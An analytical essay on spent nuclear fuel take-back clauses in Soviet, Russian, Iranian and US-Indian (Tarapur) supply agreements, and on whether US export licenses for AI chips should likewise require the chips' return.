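# Spent fuel take-back clauses in nuclear supply contracts, and whether AI chip export licenses should require return

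## Spent reactor fuel, AI chips and the two ways of getting exports back

A country that exports something dangerous may later want it back. It can include a return duty in the sale, which obliges the buyer to give the goods back at an agreed point. Or it can sell outright and later attempt a buyback, a purchase from a holder who is free to refuse. Nuclear suppliers have used return duties for decades. The Soviet Union supplied fuel for Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe and took it back after use, and Russia has continued the practice in some later contracts. A take-back clause requires the buyer to return the spent fuel (fuel that has been used in a reactor) and the supplier to accept it, though the legal forms vary.

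The United States requires a license to export many AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and a license could in principle require their return. Whether it should depends partly on how well return requirements for reactor fuel have worked compared with buying the fuel back, and partly on whether chips resemble spent fuel in the ways that matter.

### From delivery to storage

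Nuclear fuel arrives at a power plant in assemblies, which are bundles of long metal tubes that hold uranium pellets. Fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive. According to Energy Encyclopedia, an online reference work, 1,000 kg of fresh fuel contains 33 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and keeps the reactor going, and 967 kg of uranium-238, which mostly does not split.

The reactor that matters most here is the VVER, the Soviet and Russian pressurized-water design. In a VVER-1000, one of the larger versions, operators replace 50 to 55 assemblies a year, a third of the core, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. Each assembly therefore spends about three years in the reactor. During that time, most of the uranium-235 splits into lighter elements, called fission products, and some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The same 1,000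 kg comes out with 8 kg of uranium-235, 943 kg of uranium-238, 35 kg of fission products, 8.9 kg of plutonium and a few kilograms of other heavy isotopes.

The fission products make the fuel intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat long after the chain reaction has stopped. Operators move the assemblies to a deep pool beside the reactor, where the water cools them and shields the staff. The fuel stays there for several years before it is practical to transport.

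Even then, spent fuel is hard to transport. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes TUK-141O hot tests* describes the TUK-141O, a Russian transport cask that weighs over 100 tonnes and holds just 18 VVER assemblies. It is designed for a heat load of up to 36 kilowatts, so each assembly may still give off as much heat as an electric kettle. One year's discharge from a VVER-1000 fills about three such casks. Strana Rosatom, a publication of Russia's state nuclear corporation, describes a cask of the same capacity that weighs up to about 117 tonnes when full and can store fuel for three to five years while the operator gathers enough for a shipment. The plant's buildings limit how big a cask can be.

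The TUK-141O first carried irradiated fuel by rail from the Balakovo plant to Mayak, a nuclear complex near the Urals, in three days, and workers there unloaded the assemblies into another pool to await processing. Spent fuel typically makes several trips between storage, reprocessing and disposal sites, and Bangladesh Post's *Russia's integrated strategy for spent fuel management* notes that each one requires extra safety and security measures. Cristina Chuen's *Russian Spent Nuclear Fuel* reports experts' concern that nuclear material is most exposed to terrorists in transit, and mentions a dangerous railway accident involving spent fuel from Bulgaria. The security gained by taking fuel back therefore has to outweigh the risk of moving it.

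Once the spent fuel arrives, the supplier can store it or reprocess it. Storage may be wet, in pools, or dry, in sealed containers cooled by air. Nuclear Engineering International's *RBMK used fuel storage begins at Zheleznogorsk* explains that at this Siberian site, outside air rises through the dry storage chambers without human intervention, and the design allows for at least 50 years of storage. That building takes fuel from the RBMK, a different Soviet reactor type. Reprocessing chemically separates spent fuel into uranium, plutonium and waste. At Mayak, operators turn the waste into glass for long-term storage.

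Most of the spent fuel that Russia takes back seems to wait in storage, although Soviet and Russian officials usually spoke of taking it back "for reprocessing". Mayak's reprocessing plant has a nominal capacity of 400 tonnes a year but has historically handled 110 to 130, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel reprocessing at Mayak in 2024* (2025). For a long time the plant could not treat VVER-1000 fuel at all. When it received its first trainload, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia had accumulated more than 6,000 tonnes of such fuel and was adding some 200 tonnes a year. If fuel kept arriving at that rate, Mayak would need about 30 years to clear the store, even running at full nominal capacity and taking nothing else. In the early 2000s Minatom, the Russian atomic energy ministry that preceded Rosatom, planned to hold imported fuel for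 40 to 60 years before reprocessing it. For at least the first few decades, therefore, returning fuel to Russia mainly changes where it is stored.

### The plutonium

That change of place matters because of the plutonium. Cochran, Bowling and Powers (1996), in *Difficult Legacy*, a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, put the plutonium content of VVER spent fuel at about 9 kg per tonne, in line with the 8.9 kg above. They estimated that a VVER-1000 discharges 19 to 21 tonnes a year when it runs at 70 percent of its full output. Taking 20 tonnes as the middle of that range:

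20 tonnes × 9 kg per tonne = 180 kg of plutonium a year

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, measures such amounts in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the figure for plutonium as 8 kg. One VVER-1000 thus produces about 22 significant quantities of plutonium a year, and ten years of spent fuel left at the plant would hold about 225.

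The amount discharged depends on how hard the reactor runs. At 90 percent output, with the fuel used to the same degree, the reactor would discharge nearer 26 tonnes of fuel, containing about 230 kg of plutonium. Even reactors that run poorly produce a lot of plutonium. Cochran and colleagues calculated that Bulgaria's six reactors, which ran at an average of only 43 percent in 1994, still discharged fuel containing roughly 486 kg of it that year.

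This plutonium can't be used until a reprocessing plant separates it from the rest of the spent fuel, which includes fission products whose radiation would injure anyone who handled an assembly without heavy shielding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) traces reprocessing to the American bomb programme of the Second World War, which used some of the plutonium it recovered in the weapon dropped on Nagasaki. A state that has spent fuel but no reprocessing plant could still obtain the plutonium, but doing so would take time and effort that others might notice.

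The radiation barrier also weakens with age. Chuen writes that Minatom wanted to store spent fuel for decades partly because most of the hazardous radioactive elements decay over about 50 years, which makes reprocessing easier. Fuel left abroad for that long would also be easier for anyone else to reprocess, because it becomes less dangerous to handle but keeps most of its plutonium. This gives a supplier a reason to set a date for the fuel's return as well as requiring it.

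Weapons designers prefer plutonium that is about 93 percent plutonium-239, which comes from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor. Power plants leave their fuel in much longer, and the plutonium in it, called "reactor-grade", is usually less than 80 percent plutonium-239. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that both a newcomer and an advanced nuclear state could make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium, although it is less convenient. The report rejects the belief, which some people have taken from the name, that the material is useless for bombs. It adds that every state with plutonium weapons had until then chosen to make weapons-grade material for them. A power reactor's spent fuel is therefore probably not the first choice of a government that wants a bomb and has time to prepare, but a government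 with nothing better available might still use it.

The plutonium still exists after the fuel moves to Russia, and eventual reprocessing makes it much easier to steal. Cochran and colleagues objected to large-scale Russian reprocessing for this reason. Russia now makes some of the separated plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel for its BN-800 reactor, which has run entirely on such fuel since 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel reprocessing in Russia in 2016-2024* (2025). A better answer to the objection is that Russia already has nuclear weapons, so another 180 kg a year changes little about what its government could do, while the same amount could allow a state without weapons to build them. The security case for take-back rests on that difference, and it holds only if the supplier guards the material and accounts for it well.

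### Spent fuel as a burden

Buyers have usually paid to have their spent fuel taken away, whereas they would want payment for giving it up if it were simply valuable. Ukraine paid Russia $330 per kilogram in 1999 to take its spent fuel, after a dispute over a $45 increase, and Bellona put the annual cost of the shipments at $100–120 million. Keeping the fuel was also expensive. Officials at the Zaporizhzhia plant estimated they would need 380 more concrete containers, each three metres across, to store 50 years' worth of fuel on site.

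A lack of storage space can be a stronger reason than money to return spent fuel. A plant with a full pool must eventually stop generating because it has nowhere to put the next batch of assemblies. By 1996 the storage pools at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant were nearing capacity, and the Bulgarian government had approached Russia about taking the fuel. A few years later Yevgeny Velikhov, the president of Russia's Kurchatov Institute, argued that Russia would win orders for power plants abroad if it was willing to import spent fuel, because the customers wanted to send it back.

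So returning spent fuel can serve both safety and convenience, since the supplier wants the plutonium out of the buyer's hands and the buyer wants the fuel out of its pool. A buyer that is glad to be rid of its fuel hardly needs to be forced to return it, so its compliance with a take-back clause may owe more to its storage problem than to the clause. The two interests can also diverge. A plant that has paid for dry storage is in less of a hurry, and a government may regard its spent fuel as a future source of energy or quietly value the option of extracting the plutonium.

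Returning spent fuel passes the burden to the supplier, whose citizens may object. Minatom told the Russian parliament that spent fuel was a valuable energy resource and that reprocessing could bring in up to $1 billion a year. Opponents saw it as waste that would stay in Russia indefinitely. In 2000, Chuen writes, some 200 organisations submitted more than 2.5 million signatures for a referendum on imports, but the authorities ruled about 800,000 of them invalid, so the referendum did not take place. A supplier that promises to take fuel back is therefore making a real commitment, which domestic politics can put in doubt.

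### AI chips and export licenses

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time, as training and running AI models requires. Companies mount the chips in servers and install the servers by the thousand in data centers. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* defines an export license as a government document that authorizes a specific export. Most American exports don't need a license, but advanced AI chips do for many destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licenses for these chips.

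BIS began its present series of controls in October 2022. Its stated reasons, repeated in a 2024 Federal Register rule on data centers, include the use of AI in electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance, with China as the main concern. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the broader purpose as limiting the computing power available to Chinese companies for building and using the most advanced models, including civilian ones. Possession of the chips is only part of the problem, because a Chinese firm can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to align the treatment of such remote access with the controls on physical shipments.

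Chips can be hard to find once they are abroad. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, leaving more than a third unaccounted for, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia later said that visits to further warehouses had located "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. US officials find the task no easier, because they depend on the host government's help when they work abroad. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that BIS agents made an on-site check with Singaporean law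 enforcement in June 2025.

The number of chips diverted to China is disputed. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, 1.5 times the output of a VVER-1000 reactor, ended up in China. Nvidia replied, in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". Whatever the exact number, a government cannot buy back or recall chips that it cannot find.

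Even when the United States knows where exported chips are, its control over them is indirect. The November 2026 rule gives data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Because the threat concerns future shipments, it may well work on an operator that wants more American chips, but it has much less force against one that has all it needs or buys through smugglers.

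Spent fuel is easier to control than AI chips in almost every respect. It is hot, radioactive and very heavy to move, and it leaves the reactor on a schedule that inspectors can follow. Nobody can use the plutonium in it until somebody separates it, so returning the fuel promptly prevents the main harm. A chip does its good and its harm while it runs, so if it is due back only when the owner has finished with it, most of the harm may already be done. Requiring it back earlier would mean taking a working machine from an owner who, unlike a reactor operator with a full storage pool, has no need to get rid of it and quite possibly has customers still paying to use it.

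## What a take-back clause obliges each side to do

Russia and Iran set out the duty to return spent fuel in one sentence, which they added in 2005 to Article 5 of their 1992 agreement to build a nuclear power plant in Iran. In an English version in the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (*Protocol amending Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*), Iranian organizations "shall transfer" the plant's spent fuel and Russian organizations "shall accept" it, each in accordance with its own country's legislation. The transfer comes after "technological conservation" (presumably cooling in the pool) in the plant's storage facilities. Russia takes the fuel for "provisional technological storage with subsequent recycling" (presumably reprocessing).

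A complete take-back clause would specify who must send the fuel, who must accept it, when it must be returned, who owns it in the meantime, who pays, where the reprocessing waste goes, and what happens if one side breaks its promise. The Article 5 sentence is definite only about the first two.

### What Article 5 settles and what it leaves open

A take-back clause has to oblige the buyer to send its spent fuel and the supplier to accept it. If the supplier may refuse, the buyer can be left with a full storage pool. A clause that binds only the supplier gives the buyer a disposal service, but the buyer can still keep fuel if it wants the plutonium. Article 5 contains both duties, although it places them on unnamed "organizations". The two governments made the agreement and presumably answer for those organizations, but the plant's operator would still need a contract with someone in Russia.

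The timing is much looser. Fuel isn't due for return while it is still cooling, and the sentence sets no limit on how long it may cool. Three years in the pool would satisfy it, and arguably thirty would too. A supplier would want a deadline for return as well as a minimum cooling time, because old fuel is easier to reprocess.

Article 5 contains nothing on ownership or price, though ownership can affect who pays. In 2003 Russia's atomic energy minister, Aleksandr Rumyantsev, accepted Iran's view that the fuel it had bought was Iranian property and that Russia would have to pay for it, according to *Russia to buy back spent nuclear fuel burnt in Iranian reactor* (Kudrik 2003). Ukraine, by contrast, was paying Russia to take its fuel, so Russia and Iran had no settled practice to follow on who pays. Leaving the price open can also weaken the duty to return the fuel, because if the parties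 have to agree on a price before the fuel moves, either can delay the return by holding out for a better one.

Even where both sides agree that ownership will pass to the supplier, they must decide when. The IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) discusses this problem for shared waste repositories. Ownership could pass when the receiving country inspects the material before shipment, when the material crosses the border, or when it reaches the site. The choice affects who is responsible if something goes wrong in transit. The report adds that spent fuel is a difficult case because some owners regard it as a resource, and that a cooling period could delay the transfer by 30 to 50 years.

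Article 5 also leaves open where the waste goes. It provides for reprocessing but not for what remains afterwards, so the destination depends on Russian law on returned waste and on any contract between the parties.

The sentence also sets no penalty for a breach. The obvious sanction is to stop selling fresh fuel, which would hurt a buyer that has no other supplier. But this threat loses its force at the end of the reactor's life, because the last load of spent fuel is due for return when the buyer needs no more fresh fuel. If the buyer has been slow with earlier returns, a large amount of spent fuel could still be outstanding by then.

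The reference to each side's legislation can be read narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow reading, the organizations must follow their countries' rules on licensing, transport and the environment when they transfer the fuel. Under the broad reading, the duty lasts only as long as national law permits it. A Russian ban on importing foreign spent fuel would then end the duty to accept the fuel, and an Iranian law reserving spent fuel as a national resource would end the duty to send it. The narrow reading seems more natural, since "shall" would otherwise mean very little. A state ordinarily cannot excuse breaking a treaty by pointing to its own laws, but that excuse is harder to dismiss when the treaty itself refers to those laws.

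Governments often leave prices and schedules to commercial contracts, so Russia and Iran may have settled these points elsewhere. But because the treaty sentence omits them, it would on its own give Russia a weak case if Iran kept the fuel in its pool for decades.

### Leases, buybacks, consent rights and reprocessing contracts

Several other arrangements also give a supplier some say over spent fuel, and people easily confuse them with take-back.

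| Arrangement | Who owns the fuel during use | Must the user give it up? | Must the supplier take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-back clause | Usually the user | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel lease | The supplier | Yes, when the lease ends | Only if the lease provides for it |
| Buyback | The user | Only after agreeing to sell | Only after agreeing to buy |
| Consent right | Usually the user | No | No |
| Reprocessing contract with waste return | The user | Yes, for treatment | The reprocessor takes the fuel but sends the waste back |

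In a fuel lease, the supplier keeps ownership and the reactor operator pays to use the fuel. This removes the argument that Iran made in 2003, because a supplier does not have to buy its own property. A lease does not by itself determine where the fuel goes, and the IAEA group envisaged that leased fuel might go to a third country or a regional storage centre. The group also described the old Soviet practice as returning spent fuel "to Soviet ownership", which implies that the customers had owned it in between and that the arrangement was therefore a sale with a take-back clause.

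Payment terms do not reliably show whether a deal is a lease. India owned the first fuel that the United States supplied for the Tarapur plant, but its payments looked much like rent. For ten years, India was to pay interest at the same rate that American reactor operators paid to use government fuel, and it was to repay the capital over the following ten.

A buyback is a purchase that the fuel's holder may refuse. If the holder must surrender the fuel, the transfer is a return, even if the supplier has promised in advance to pay for it. By this definition, Russia was negotiating a buyback with Iran in 2003, as described in Kudrik's headline. In 2005, Iran became obliged to return the fuel, but the price was unsettled.

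A consent right lets the supplier approve or forbid reprocessing the fuel or transferring it to another country, but it doesn't oblige anyone to return the fuel. Kudrik cites estimates that the United States holds such rights over about 80 percent of the world's spent fuel, and notes that the Asian countries whose spent fuel Russia hoped to take could not send it there without American consent.

Under the reprocessing contracts that Britain and France offered, the customer sent its spent fuel abroad and later received the waste. This gives a plant with a full pool more time, but the customer must eventually deal with the waste. The arrangement may also be worse for security than leaving the fuel alone. The IAEA group warned that the common practice of returning the products of reprocessing, which include separated plutonium, to the customer creates a proliferation risk.

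### Tarapur: a veto without a return duty

The difference between a consent right and a take-back clause decided what happened to the fuel at Tarapur, a plant north of Bombay with two American reactors. In August 1963, the United States and India signed an agreement for the plant that was to last 30 years. The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the plant needed, and India agreed to use no other supplier's fuel there (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965).

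India kept title to the uranium it bought. It could reprocess the spent fuel in its own facilities only "upon a joint determination of the parties" that the agreed safeguards (inspections and records to guard against military use) could work there. It also needed American approval to send the material abroad. If the plant produced more plutonium than India's peaceful programme required, the United States had the first option to buy the excess at its domestic price at the time.

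The agreement did contain return duties, but only for exceptional cases. If India broke its guarantees and didn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could demand the equipment and nuclear material back. It could also ask for the material it had supplied, with compensation, if either side ended the agreement because they could not agree on terms for transferring inspections to the IAEA. This second right presumably lapsed in 1971, when the IAEA took over the inspections.

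Ordinarily, India had no duty to send its spent fuel to the United States, and the United States had no duty to accept it. Under the agreement, nuclear material that the plant did not currently need would stay in storage at Tarapur unless both sides agreed otherwise.

Neither government seems to have expected a deadlock. The US Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy that India planned to build its own reprocessing plant and that the agreement would permit its use, subject to safeguards. The joint determination, which had looked like a technical check, became a political one after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

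Later that year Homi Sethna, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, offered to sell plutonium from Tarapur back to the United States at an agreed price, except for whatever the plant needed to recycle as fuel. His letter, part of which survives in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed License to Export Low Enriched Uranium to India* (1979), linked the offer to continued American deliveries. The sale evidently never happened, because the plutonium was still in India years later.

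By 1977 India and the United States disagreed about what to do with the fuel. When the American ambassador raised its disposal that June, an Indian official replied that disposal was relevant only if the fuel was not reprocessed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He added that India had built its reprocessing plant at Tarapur with American knowledge and approval, and that the United States had not answered an IAEA enquiry about whether safeguards could work there.

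The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* records a blunter exchange in October 1980. The Indian negotiator, Eric Gonsalves, said that storage space would eventually run out, that the agreement required the United States to decide, and that India could not accept an indefinite delay. Thomas Pickering replied that the United States did not reprocess power reactor fuel at home, discouraged other countries from doing so, and was unlikely to change its position. In the American view, both governments had to approve before India could reprocess. Gonsalves said that India's legal position was the opposite, and wondered aloud whether India should reprocess without American approval.

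A 1978 U.S. law required countries like India to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection to keep receiving American fuel, and India refused. The State Department warned, in a fact sheet printed in the U.S. Senate hearing record *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), that India would regard a cut-off as releasing it from its own obligations, including the American veto on reprocessing. The United States had meant its fuel supply to give it leverage over India, but the spent fuel now gave India leverage as well. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified at the same hearing, called the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel "a kind of hostage" and put it at over 1,000 kg, or about 125 significant quantities.

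By April 1981 the Americans were telling India that they could offer no hope of further fuel supplies. The Indian Parliament's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, telling MPs that a domestic American law could not apply retroactively to an existing agreement. His case was reasonable, because the 1963 agreement made exports of equipment subject to each country's laws but its article on fuel sales had no such qualification. The fuel still stopped, which suggests that leaving out the words "in accordance with legislation" protects a buyer less than it might hope.

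France later took over the deliveries, and the dispute turned to what would happen when the agreement expired in 1993. India maintained that it could then use the plutonium for any purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief for the American side from about 1984, argued that the restrictions would continue and urged the United States to threaten to cut off the fuel supply while it still could. Business India (1993) reported that, shortly before the agreement expired, India offered to continue IAEA safeguards for two months and then conclude an annual arrangement. The offer eased the immediate worry about weapons but left the spent fuel in India.

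Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) seems to have been premature in announcing that the United States had finally conceded India's right to reprocess. India Environment Portal's *India should have right to reprocess spent fuel* quotes an Indian official as saying, about 40 years after the original agreement, that India could neither reprocess the Tarapur fuel nor send it back, and was "at a loss as to what to do with it".

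The experience with Tarapur made India insist on firm reprocessing rights before it would buy more American reactors. Officials told Varadarajan (2009) that any uncertainty would be a deal breaker. India got most of what it wanted in 2010, when the United States consented to reprocessing in advance, which it had previously done only for Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community, according to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*. But the consent applies to two new reprocessing plants, which India had not yet built when the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* described the deal. The United States also kept the right to suspend its consent, as Chellaney's *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) pointed out.

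In *Bribes for Nuclear Deal*, the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney blames the United States for the stockpile, writing that it refused either to take the fuel or to let India reprocess it. The claim about reprocessing is well supported, at least for the Carter years, but the claim that the United States refused to take the fuel is less clear-cut, because India in the 1970s wanted to keep the plutonium it needed and treated disposal as a fallback. The veto probably did prevent large-scale reprocessing of the Tarapur fuel, which is what the United States most wanted from it, but it could not get the plutonium out of India. To do that, the United States would have had to oblige India to send the fuel and then accept it on American soil.

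### The IAEA expert group's doubts

The IAEA group's main doubt about take-back in general was whether suppliers would accept other countries' fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, had appointed the group in June 2004 to study ways for countries to share nuclear fuel services. It reported on 22 February 2005, five days before Article 5's new sentence came into force.

The group liked the idea in principle. Leasing fuel and taking it back would avoid most proliferation risks and leave no security risk in the customer's country. An arrangement between one supplier and one customer would be easy to set up and would permanently solve the customer's waste problem. The group considered leasing fairly straightforward, and take-back more controversial but more important for non-proliferation.

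In the group's model, the supplier's government would announce a plan for the spent fuel when it issued the export license for the fresh fuel. The weak point was that the government might be unwilling, or politically unable, to carry out the plan. Voters might tolerate waste from reactors that powered their own homes, but would see less reason to accept it from reactors that served other countries. Many countries had laws against importing spent fuel, and only Russia was ready to take back fuel it had supplied. The group concluded that a lease with take-back needed "an ironclad guarantee" of removal, without which the arrangement was "moot".

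The group was also concerned that a customer with one supplier would depend on that supplier's good faith for decades, and that other countries might worry about the plutonium the supplier was collecting. It suggested that customers could lease from several suppliers, which would protect their deliveries of fresh fuel but would not guarantee that anybody removed the spent fuel. It also suggested that the IAEA could arrange regional storage sites. The supplier's voters would then not have to accept the spent fuel, but voters in the host country would, and the group itself expected slogans about the "dumping ground of the world".

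Another option was partial take-back, in which the supplier would accept solidified waste equivalent to the fission products in the spent fuel. This might appeal to a customer that mainly wanted to get rid of its waste, but it would do little for security unless the parties also agreed on who kept the plutonium.

The demand for an ironclad guarantee is probably too strict. No government can bind every later parliament, and Article 5, which refers to national legislation, falls well short of that standard. A promise kept for only 20 years would still remove 20 years' worth of plutonium, or about 3.6 tonnes from a single VVER-1000. The group's better point was that a country that doubts its supplier's promise has good reason to build its own storage, or even its own reprocessing plant, and may then no longer want to send the fuel back.

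## Soviet take-back from Eastern Europe and Finland, before and after 1991

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union's customers sent spent fuel back to it, in some cases without paying. After the Soviet collapse, Russia wanted payment, its law on accepting the fuel became unclear, and the trains ran irregularly or stopped. By the time the IAEA group reported, several of the former customers had lost confidence in their supplier and built their own storage.

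*The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (Högselius and Klüppelberg, 2024) treats the plants in Central Europe and Finland as extensions of a single Soviet system, in which mines, fuel factories, reactors and reprocessing plants depended on one another and on the railways between them. After 1991, new borders divided that system. Returning fuel had been almost an internal routine, but now it required contracts, transit permits and the consent of several parliaments.

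### Why Moscow wanted the fuel back

Soviet planners wanted to recover the material in spent fuel, and Kaijser and Högselius (2007), in the Swedish study *Resurs eller avfall?* ("Resource or waste?"), explain why reprocessing seemed obvious to them in the 1950s. They did not yet know how much uranium the country had, and the first deposits were in places that were very hard to reach. They had already spent heavily on reprocessing for the weapons programme, and they expected to move on to breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use but depend on reprocessing to supply it.

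Mayak's civil reprocessing plant, RT-1, opened in 1977. It treated fuel from VVERs, submarines and research reactors, and its main product was uranium with 2.4 percent uranium-235, the level RBMK reactors need. Högselius (2010), in *The Decay of Communism*, found that the Soviet Union had no use for the separated plutonium because its breeder programme failed.

Control was also a motive. According to Kaijser and Högselius, Moscow did not let its Eastern European allies develop their own ways of handling spent fuel, so they had to export it. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, dates a strict Soviet policy on nuclear exports to 1958 and reports that Soviet officials often told the Americans that the return of spent fuel was part of general Soviet policy.

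Soviet officials were less forthcoming about particular countries. American officials repeatedly asked whether Cuba, where the Soviet Union was building a power plant, would have to return its spent fuel. They got only the general answer, although a supplier determined to recover the plutonium could easily have said yes. A trade journal reported in 1983 that the fuel might stay in Cuban pools for longer than the two years normal at Soviet-supplied plants.

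Participants in the Finnish negotiations remember differently whether the Soviet side required Finland to return its spent fuel. Kalevi Numminen, who headed the nuclear committee of the power company Imatran Voima (IVO), recalled that the Soviet side demanded the fuel back, formally to prevent proliferation. Antti Vuorinen, of the Finnish radiation safety authority, recalled that it left the choice to Finland. These conflicting accounts make Finland harder to use as a test case, even though it was outside the Soviet bloc and had more freedom to refuse.

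The Soviet Union's handling of the fuel is better evidence than these recollections. In the early 1980s the breeder programme fell behind, Mayak had technical trouble and reprocessing slowed. The Soviet Union told plants with VVER-440 reactors to build more storage, enough for up to ten years' fuel, although it could have brought the fuel home to wait there. Large stores went up in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland. The Soviet Union also enriched uranium for Finland's other nuclear company, TVO, which had Swedish reactors, but showed little interest when TVO asked about returning the spent fuel. Both decisions left plutonium abroad that the Soviet Union could have collected.

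The Soviet Union probably gave its allies no choice about returning their fuel because it wanted control, but reprocessing explains which fuel moved and when. I don't think the delays mean the Soviets were indifferent to plutonium.

 

The Soviet Union's allies had no reprocessing plants of their own, and Soviet power over their governments meant that keeping spent fuel in local pools for a few extra years was a small risk.

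### What the customers agreed to and what they sent

The Soviet Union tied the return of spent fuel to its reactor construction agreements. Hungary's arrangement dated from a 1966 nuclear cooperation agreement that covered construction of the Paks plant. Finland accepted the principle of returning fuel in a 1969 agreement, a year before IVO ordered two reactors for its Loviisa plant.

Finland paid for the service, and the Soviet Union kept both the plutonium and the waste. This was convenient for IVO, which hardly needed to study deep disposal. Some influential Finns objected that the fuel was a valuable resource, but they lost the argument. Vuorinen later recalled that his agency did not regard the handling of the fuel in the Soviet Union as its problem.

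Bulgaria paid nothing to return its spent fuel to the Soviet Union. Under what Kudrik (1998) calls the "zero-value" principle, the Soviets assumed that the recovered uranium and plutonium were worth as much as the reprocessing cost. Since the Soviets had no use for the plutonium, this assumption was generous and in effect subsidized Bulgaria.

The table compares these promises with what the plants sent. Most of the details come from Cochran and colleagues.

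| Country and plant | Terms before 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Kozloduy | Return free of charge | 21 shipments to Mayak from 1979 to 1988 |
| Czechoslovakia, Bohunice | Take-back agreement | Fuel went to Mayak |
| Czechoslovakia, Dukovany | The same agreement | Fuel went only to Bohunice |
| Hungary, Paks | Return under the 1966 agreement | Shipments began in 1989 |
| Finland, Loviisa | Return for payment | 13 shipments from 1981 to 1994, 280 tonnes in all |
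| Ukraine, several plants | Part of the Soviet Union | VVER fuel went to Russia until 1992; RBMK fuel stayed |
| Lithuania, Ignalina | Take-back agreement | No fuel left |

Finland's record is the easiest to measure. At the end of 1994, the pools at the Loviisa plant held about 141 tonnes of spent fuel, roughly a third of the plant's total, and the rest had gone to Mayak.

Dukovany's fuel replaced older fuel that Bohunice had sent to Mayak. This made sense while both plants were in Czechoslovakia, which was returning some of its fuel and had a single large store for the rest. It made much less sense after the country split, leaving the store in Slovakia and Dukovany in the Czech Republic.

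Lithuania had a take-back agreement but returned no spent fuel, because its two reactors, at Ignalina, were RBMKs. RBMK spent fuel contains about 5 kg of plutonium per tonne, against 9 kg for VVER fuel, and Soviet planners had decided that reprocessing it would be uneconomical. But Cochran and colleagues estimated that Ignalina could discharge 105 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 525 kg of plutonium, more than they calculated for all six Bulgarian reactors in 1994.

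Before 1991 this plutonium was on Soviet territory, so leaving it at the power plant kept it under Soviet control. After independence it was in a foreign country, and Russia still did not collect it. The on-site store was full by the end of 1994, and the power plant began putting fuel into casks. This is fairly strong evidence that what Russia took back depended on the reprocessing plant rather than the agreement.

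Even for the fuel it was built to treat, RT-1 was too small in practice. The 26 VVER-440 reactors that Cochran and colleagues counted in 1996 would together discharge about 320 tonnes a year at 70 percent output:

26 reactors × 12.3 tonnes = 320 tonnes a year

That is within the plant's nominal capacity of 400 tonnes but more than twice the 110 to 130 tonnes that it has usually handled.

### Russian prices and Russian law

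Free take-back of spent fuel ended when the Soviet Union did. Bulgaria's agreement expired in 1990, Mayak began demanding payment in 1991, and Bulgaria suspended its shipments. Czechoslovakia had decided in 1990 to stop exporting spent fuel because of the cost.

Russia passed an environmental protection law in December 1991. Its Article 50 banned the import of radioactive waste and materials from other countries for storage or burial. Ukraine was now a foreign country, so the ban stopped its shipments in 1992, although the fuel was going to the same Siberian store as before.

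Minatom had several ways around the ban. It argued that spent fuel was a resource, not waste, and that the law allowed imports for reprocessing. According to Kaijser and Högselius, Russian officials also treated the Eastern European and Finnish fuel as "leased", so that its return did not count as an import. Chuen describes a narrower exception for contracts that predated the law, and says most of these expired in the mid-1990s.

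In January 1995 President Yeltsin issued a decree allowing Krasnoyarsk-26, the Siberian complex now called Zheleznogorsk, to accept foreign spent fuel for temporary storage before reprocessing. The lower house of parliament challenged the decree in the Constitutional Court, which refused to hear the case. In April a second decree dropped temporary storage and called for the products of reprocessing to go back to the customer.

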